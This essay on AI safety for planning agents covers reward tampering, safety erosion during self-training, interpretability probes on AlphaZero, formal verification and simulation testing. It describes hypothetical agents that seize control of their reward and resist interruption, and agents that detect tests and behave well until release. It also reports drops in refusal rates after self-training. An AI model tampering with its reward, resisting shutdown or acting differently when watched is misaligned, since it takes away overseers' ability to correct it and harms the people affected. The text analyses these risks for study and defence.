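Suppose a person inspects a room every day and sends an agent a number between 0 and 1 for how tidy it is. The agent's model could attribute its rewards to the tidiness of the room or to the number it receives. Every reward so far fits both explanations, just as every recording of the torch and the barrel fitted both sets of rules. The agent can test the explanations by sending itself a 1, but the test can have only one result, because whatever number arrives is the reward.

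An agent that plans ahead has a reason to try this even if it thinks the second explanation unlikely. If tidying earns 0.6 a day, it brings in 600 over 1,000 days. Sending itself a 1 every day would earn 1,000 if the second explanation is right, and if it is wrong, a single test costs one day's reward. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the second explanation. Trying the test then has an expected total of

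p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 599.4

which is more than 600 whenever p is above about 0.15%.

Once an agent controlled its reward, it would have a reason to stop anyone from interrupting it, and more resources would always make that control a little more secure. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the outcome as a competition for energy that could leave people with none for growing food.

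The argument works only for an agent that meets several conditions:

- It can think of explanations for its reward at least as well as a person can.
- It understands what it could gain from a test, and the test is cheap.
- It has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended.
- Its actions are varied enough to reach the source of the reward.
- It can outwit the people who would try to stop it.

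Today's game-playing systems don't meet the fourth condition. For example, no chess move gives MuZero access to the program that scores its games. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* also notes that the assumption fails when an AI has a restricted set of actions, but that internet access could make many complex actions available.

The third condition is more controversial. The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses the objection that a trained system may not aim for reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, so an agent that has only ever tidied rooms might come to value tidy rooms rather than the reward signal. This objection is stronger for a network that only outputs actions than for MuZero, which predicts rewards and chooses actions that it predicts will lead to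 high reward. Even MuZero's values might not extend to a kind of action it had never tried. This would be goal misgeneralisation that happened to suit the designers, but they could not rely on it.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose a different design that avoids part of the problem by having the agent evaluate all its plans with its current reward function. If the fitness assistant considered rewriting its reward function to give a million points for doing nothing, it would predict that this plan produces no recorded steps and reject it. The paint shaker plan would still score highly, because it leaves the reward function alone and changes only what the wristband measures.

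Cohen and colleagues discuss five other remedies and have concerns about all of them. One has the agent plan only a short way ahead, and another has it avoid risks. In a third, *quantilisation*, the agent picks at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of always taking the best. The last two, imitating people and inferring the goal from their behaviour, need human data again.

### Self-training and earlier safety training

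Language models that practise on their own problems start with behaviour learned in earlier training. Developers usually train chatbots to refuse harmful requests before release, but the reward in a system such as Absolute Zero depends on correct answers and does nothing to preserve those refusals.

Shao and colleagues use the word *misevolution* for harmful changes that occur as a system improves itself. They tested Absolute Zero models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and found that all responded less safely to harmful requests than the models they started from. In a separate run, the researchers measured safety every ten training steps and found that it declined gradually over 200 steps, although the self-generated problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

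Some of these starting models were base models, which have not had the training that normally teaches a chatbot to refuse, so the results don't clearly show that earlier safety training was lost. Better evidence comes from SEAgent, an agent that learned to use a computer by practising on increasingly difficult tasks. The original agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. After self-training, it carried out such instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

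Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started with three small models that almost always refused harmful requests. They trained each model for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with EVOL-RL, another method that uses self-generated problems, then tested it on 520 harmful requests from a separate collection. With EVOL-RL, the refusal rates were:

| Model | Before | After |
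|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Absolute Zero produced a similar decline. Most of the loss occurred in the first 200 steps.

It is less clear that self-generated problems are to blame. *SEABench* (2026) points out that earlier research found ordinary further training on harmless data can also weaken safety behaviour. The cause may be that the new training doesn't reward refusals. A lower refusal rate means that a model is more willing to help other people pursue harmful goals, which is not evidence that it has acquired a harmful goal of its own.

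An agent can become less safe even if its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent write notes summarising what it had learned from three rounds of software tasks, then tested it with requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as a reference raised the latter figure to 66.9%. *SEABench* criticises this study for not establishing that self-improvement, rather than chance or other factors, caused the failures, and proposes a benchmark that traces each failure to a particular change in the agent.

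Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to identify the internal features that contribute most to refusals, less than 2% of the total, and add a penalty for changing them during training. When they switched these features off in the Llama model, its refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 48.7%, while interfering with randomly chosen features had no consistent effect. With the penalty, refusal rates stayed above 95% and the models improved at their tasks about as much as they did without it. The side effects are less clear. A strong penalty made the models refuse more harmless requests, but Liu and colleagues say only that they kept the rate of such refusals below 18%. They also give two different values for the penalty's strength.

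This protects behaviour a model has already learned from people. It would not help a superlearner that starts from nothing, because such a system has no refusals to preserve.

### Keeping the model and dropping the planner

All of these remedies try to restrain an agent that still pursues a goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, including Cohen, proposed removing the goal instead. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that develops theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would not act, and its training would reward accurate predictions rather than results in the world. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

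A Scientist AI could also supervise agents. Before the fitness assistant ordered a paint shaker, the Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the plan would harm or deceive the user, and another program could block the order if that probability was too high.

MuZero with its search removed would not be a Scientist AI, because its model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the reward, including harm to the user. Dreamer's model is closer because it also predicts observations. But a model that never acts would need people to run experiments for it, such as touching a torch to a barrel to see what happens. If the model chose the experiments, its proposals would begin to influence the world, and its designers would have to make sure it chose experiments only for the information they would provide.

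The main objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Lehrach and colleagues' programs encoded only the rules of a game, and adding an ordinary tree search, with no trained network, was enough to play it. Anyone with access to a Scientist AI could similarly ask it which of many plans was most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that plan and repeat. Companies would have a commercial reason to do this, because a system that books a flight is more useful than one that predicts which booking would work.

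The proposal still changes where the danger comes from. A MuZero-style agent gets its goal through training, and its designers may not know exactly what that goal is. With a Scientist AI, somebody would have to add the goal and the planner deliberately. Developers and governments could try to prevent this by controlling access, but the design would not stop anyone with a copy of the model from doing it.

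## What overseers can inspect and test

Before releasing a planning agent, or a predictor that someone could turn into one, developers need to find out what it will do. They can examine what it has learned, or watch how it behaves in tests. How much they can tell from examining it depends largely on the form of its world model.

### Three models of one greenhouse

Imagine a robot that waters plants in a greenhouse and earns a point for each plant. Some of the water runs under a door and soaks cardboard boxes in a storeroom. The boxes never affect the robot's points.

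Suppose the robot has a value-equivalent model like MuZero's. Whatever the robot does next, it will earn the same rewards with dry boxes as with soaked ones. The model can therefore give both situations the same hidden state without making any error that training would correct. If it does, nobody can build an alarm that works from the hidden state, because any function q gives the same answer twice:

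if s(dry) = s(soaked), then q(s(dry)) = q(s(soaked))

Hidden states often have spare capacity, so they may still encode the difference by chance. But training does nothing to preserve it, and an overseer who wants to prevent the damage would need to find the difference in the states predicted several steps ahead. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey, makes the general point that accurate predictions alone do not establish that a world model is safe.

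A model trained to predict video has to predict the boxes if the camera can see them, and a person can watch the robot's plan as a film. The film won't help if the storeroom is out of view, or if the network leaves out small details, as Ha and Schmidhuber's did with the road tiles. Each film also shows only one possible future. If a plan floods the storeroom once in 1,000 runs, someone watching 100 imagined runs has only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing a flood.

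A person can search a program's code for any mention of the boxes, add a missing rule and run the plan again, but only if someone thinks of the boxes. Passing tests can't replace this search, since Aguilar Martín's chess programs passed theirs without the rare rule. A program for a real greenhouse might also be longer than anyone is willing to read.

| World model | What a person can check directly | Why the soaked boxes might go unnoticed |
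|---|---|---|
| Hidden state trained on rewards and values | Predicted rewards, values and policies | Dry and soaked boxes can share a hidden state |
| Predicted video | What the camera would see in a sample of runs | They are out of view, blurred or rarely soaked |
| Program | Every rule in the code | No rule mentions them and nobody thinks to ask |

### Reading chess concepts out of AlphaZero

Researchers have had some success in interpreting networks that were not designed to be readable. AlphaZero is a useful test because it was trained without human games, so any human concepts in its network were not learned from people. It has no learned world model, but its internal numbers are as hard to interpret as MuZero's hidden states.

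McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that a computer can calculate from a chess position. Some came from the evaluation function of the chess program Stockfish 8, such as king safety and mobility. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, including forks and pins. They took positions from 100,000 games in a database of human play and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each of the network's 20 main layers produced. For each concept, layer and stage of training, they then fitted a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates the concept c from the layer's numbers z:

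c ≈ w · z + b

The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A penalty on the weights made it use only a few of the numbers, so that it could detect the concept only if the network had already computed it.

The researchers scored most of the probes on new positions with

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe estimates 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the squared errors add up to 0.5. The true values' squared differences from their average add up to 2, so r² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0.

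For Stockfish's overall evaluation, accuracy was very low at first, rose after about 16,000 of the million training steps and levelled off at 128,000. After 64,000 steps, r² exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Many other concepts began to appear around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly, and a second training run followed a similar course. Early in training, AlphaZero's value estimates mainly reflected the pieces on the board. King safety and mobility became important much later. The trained network also contained information about whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move, so it looks at least one move ahead even without tree search.

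Some concepts never became readable, especially ones about pawns. Others, such as threats, were easy to read in early layers but much harder to read in later ones, where the network had discarded the information or stored it in a more complicated form. An inspector who examined only the last layer would have missed threats and similar concepts.

McGrath and colleagues also stress that their probes measure correlation. A probe for soaked boxes in the greenhouse might instead respond to the robot's empty water tank, and it would fail if the robot emptied its tank somewhere else.

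### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes of this kind find only what someone thought to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for ideas that chess players might not have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction v among the network's internal numbers that separated them:

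v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ comes from a position on the preferred line and z⁻ from one on a worse line. Each such direction is a candidate concept. The analysis used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

The researchers next tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and checked whether it improved on the rest. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Of those that remained, 27.1% failed a novelty test, which checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games described the concept better than patterns from human games. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would be left.

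Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores are anonymous:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
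|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop directly to a particular square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work.

The improvement is encouraging, but the study was very small. Each set contained only 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts, so the fourth player's gain amounts to one extra correct answer. No comparison group solved both sets without the lesson, and the second set may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. The discarded candidates are also a concern for overseers, because a pattern that is hard to teach might still influence AlphaZero's moves.

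### Plans in an agent without a planner

An inspector would most like to read what an agent plans to do before it acts. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and was built without a world model or a search procedure. They used probes to find plans in the agent's activations, and altering those activations changed its behaviour. This is stronger evidence than McGrath and colleagues had, because it shows that the agent used the information the probes found.

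The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation. Its learned procedure resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal at the same time.

An agent may plan even if its developers didn't build a planner into it. An overseer could in principle read such a plan and stop the agent before it carries the plan out. In Sokoban, the researchers knew that a plan would consist of routes for boxes on a small grid. Nobody has a comparable description of the plans of an agent that runs a business.

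### Proving safety against an explicit model

Inspection and testing both examine a limited number of cases. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a mathematical guarantee instead. It would need three components: a world model that describes the effects of the system's actions, a *safety specification* that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the greenhouse, the specification might be that the chance of soaking the boxes in any month stays below 1 in 1,000. Overseers would not need to understand the robot's internal workings, because the proof concerns its actions.

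The strength of the guarantee depends on the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options. A trained simulator that nobody can read, which would include Dreamer's, is near the bottom. Machine-generated models of cause and effect that people can test against scientific models rank higher, followed by models that experts have fully audited, and then models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues expect programs written by language models to reach the middle levels, depending on how carefully people check the programs.

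A small calculation shows how errors in the model weaken a proof. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof guarantees safety for n steps. The system should then be safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, this gives about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Guaranteeing 99% over 1,000 steps would require ε to be about 0.00001.

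The most common objection is that someone still has to show that the model is right. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says of the proposal, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known about such practical limits for decades, and advises extreme scepticism about strong guarantees in the near term.

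Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say that a world model should include its own uncertainty, which would weaken the guarantee accordingly. No readable model can predict people accurately, but a model could list a range of possible human behaviour, and the proof would have to hold for all of it. They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that their approach at least makes those assumptions explicit.

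The last reply is fair, but it works better for assumptions someone has thought of. A designer who is unsure how much water runs under the door can include a range of amounts. But if the designer has forgotten the storeroom, they will leave it out and also underestimate ε, so the boxes would get wet even though the proof is correct.

Progress since 2024 has been mainly in software. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest effort described here, with £59 million. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the effort now concentrates on open-source tools that let many AI agents write and verify software, mainly for cybersecurity. ARIA cancelled a planned call for projects to apply AI with safety guarantees to physical systems, although earlier projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025)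 attributes the change to the speed of progress in frontier AI. The agency had originally thought that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but this turned out to be wrong.

This change also moves the work to programming, where the objection is weakest. The rules of a programming language are written down, so a model of what a piece of code does can be nearly exact. It is still unclear whether the approach can work for a greenhouse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version of it, so that software can keep checking the agent's behaviour as it learns. The paper is mostly a research agenda, but it cites earlier methods that measure how far such a simplified model departs from the original.

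### Watching agents in a simulation

In an April 2026 interview with WIRED, David Silver argued that training agents in simulation lets developers see how the agents behave before release. Failures in simulation do no real damage, and developers can repeat the same situation thousands of times. If an agent completes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate under those conditions is unlikely to be much above 3/n, or 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 tests.

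A good test record may not predict safety once conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a perfect record over a million miles. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that record no longer predicts the car's safety. Tests can also miss an existing weakness. Millions of self-play games did not expose KataGo's weakness with rings of stones.

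A more troubling possibility is that an agent good at working out the rules of its environment could also work out that it is in a test. Suppose the simulated greenhouse has three small peculiarities, such as clouds that repeat, each of which appears on 90% of simulated days and 10% of real ones. An agent that starts out undecided and observes all three, and treats them as independent, can calculate the odds that it is in a simulation:

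(0.9 / 0.1)³ = 729 to 1

If an AI system's goals differed from its developers' and it understood that they might switch it off, it would have a reason to behave well until release. Dalrymple and colleagues cite this as a case that testing alone can hardly rule out.

Agents already have some of the abilities they would need to recognise a test and behave well because of it. Language-model agents playing ARC-AGI-3 recognised some rules before those rules first took effect, and an agent in Rodionov's early experiments obtained information that the test should have withheld. Neither result involves an agent that behaved well for this reason, so they are evidence only of the abilities.

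Bad behaviour in a simulation is much more informative than good behaviour. It gives developers a specific problem to fix, whereas good behaviour becomes less reassuring as agents get better at telling simulations from real use. More realistic simulations would help, and so would probes that look for signs that an agent is making this distinction, if researchers can make such probes reliable.

### How much warning to expect

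AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman Go in three days. AlphaZero's network changed even faster. McGrath and colleagues predicted Stockfish's evaluation of chess positions from the network's activations, and most of the rise in their accuracy came between 16,000 and 128,000 training steps, about 11% of the run. If the whole run took nine hours, as AlphaZero's original chess training did, this part lasted about an hour.

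Such speed depends on how many attempts a learner needs and how many it can make in a day. AlphaGo Zero played about 1.6 million games a day, each with a definite result and an opponent of the right strength. Similar speed is plausible in other games, in some areas of formal mathematics, and in programming tasks where a computer can test a solution in seconds. The speed may not last even in these areas. The language models in Pu and colleagues' experiments stopped improving when their supply of suitable problems ran low.

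Progress should be much slower where each attempt takes a day in a laboratory or people have to judge the result. An accurate world model could speed it up. Once Dreamer 4 had learned to predict Minecraft, it practised without entering the game. An agent with an equally good model of a factory might learn a new task in days, even if collecting the data for the model had taken years. For slow, physical tasks, the arrival of such a model would be an earlier warning sign than the agent's performance.

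The world had more time to prepare for AlphaGo Zero than the three days of its training run. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol the year before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, so people who followed the field already knew that computers could play superhuman Go. The public could also follow the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026, because companies released several models that year. If a company trained a single system for a long time without releasing anything, outsiders would have no such series of scores.

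How much warning a developer gets depends on how often it checks the system during training. With weekly reviews, AlphaGo Zero could have gone from beginner to stronger than any human player between one review and the next. McGrath and colleagues had saved versions of AlphaZero from throughout its training, and their probes ran automatically. Developers could test a new system in the same way while it trains, and stop the run when a score passes a limit set in advance.
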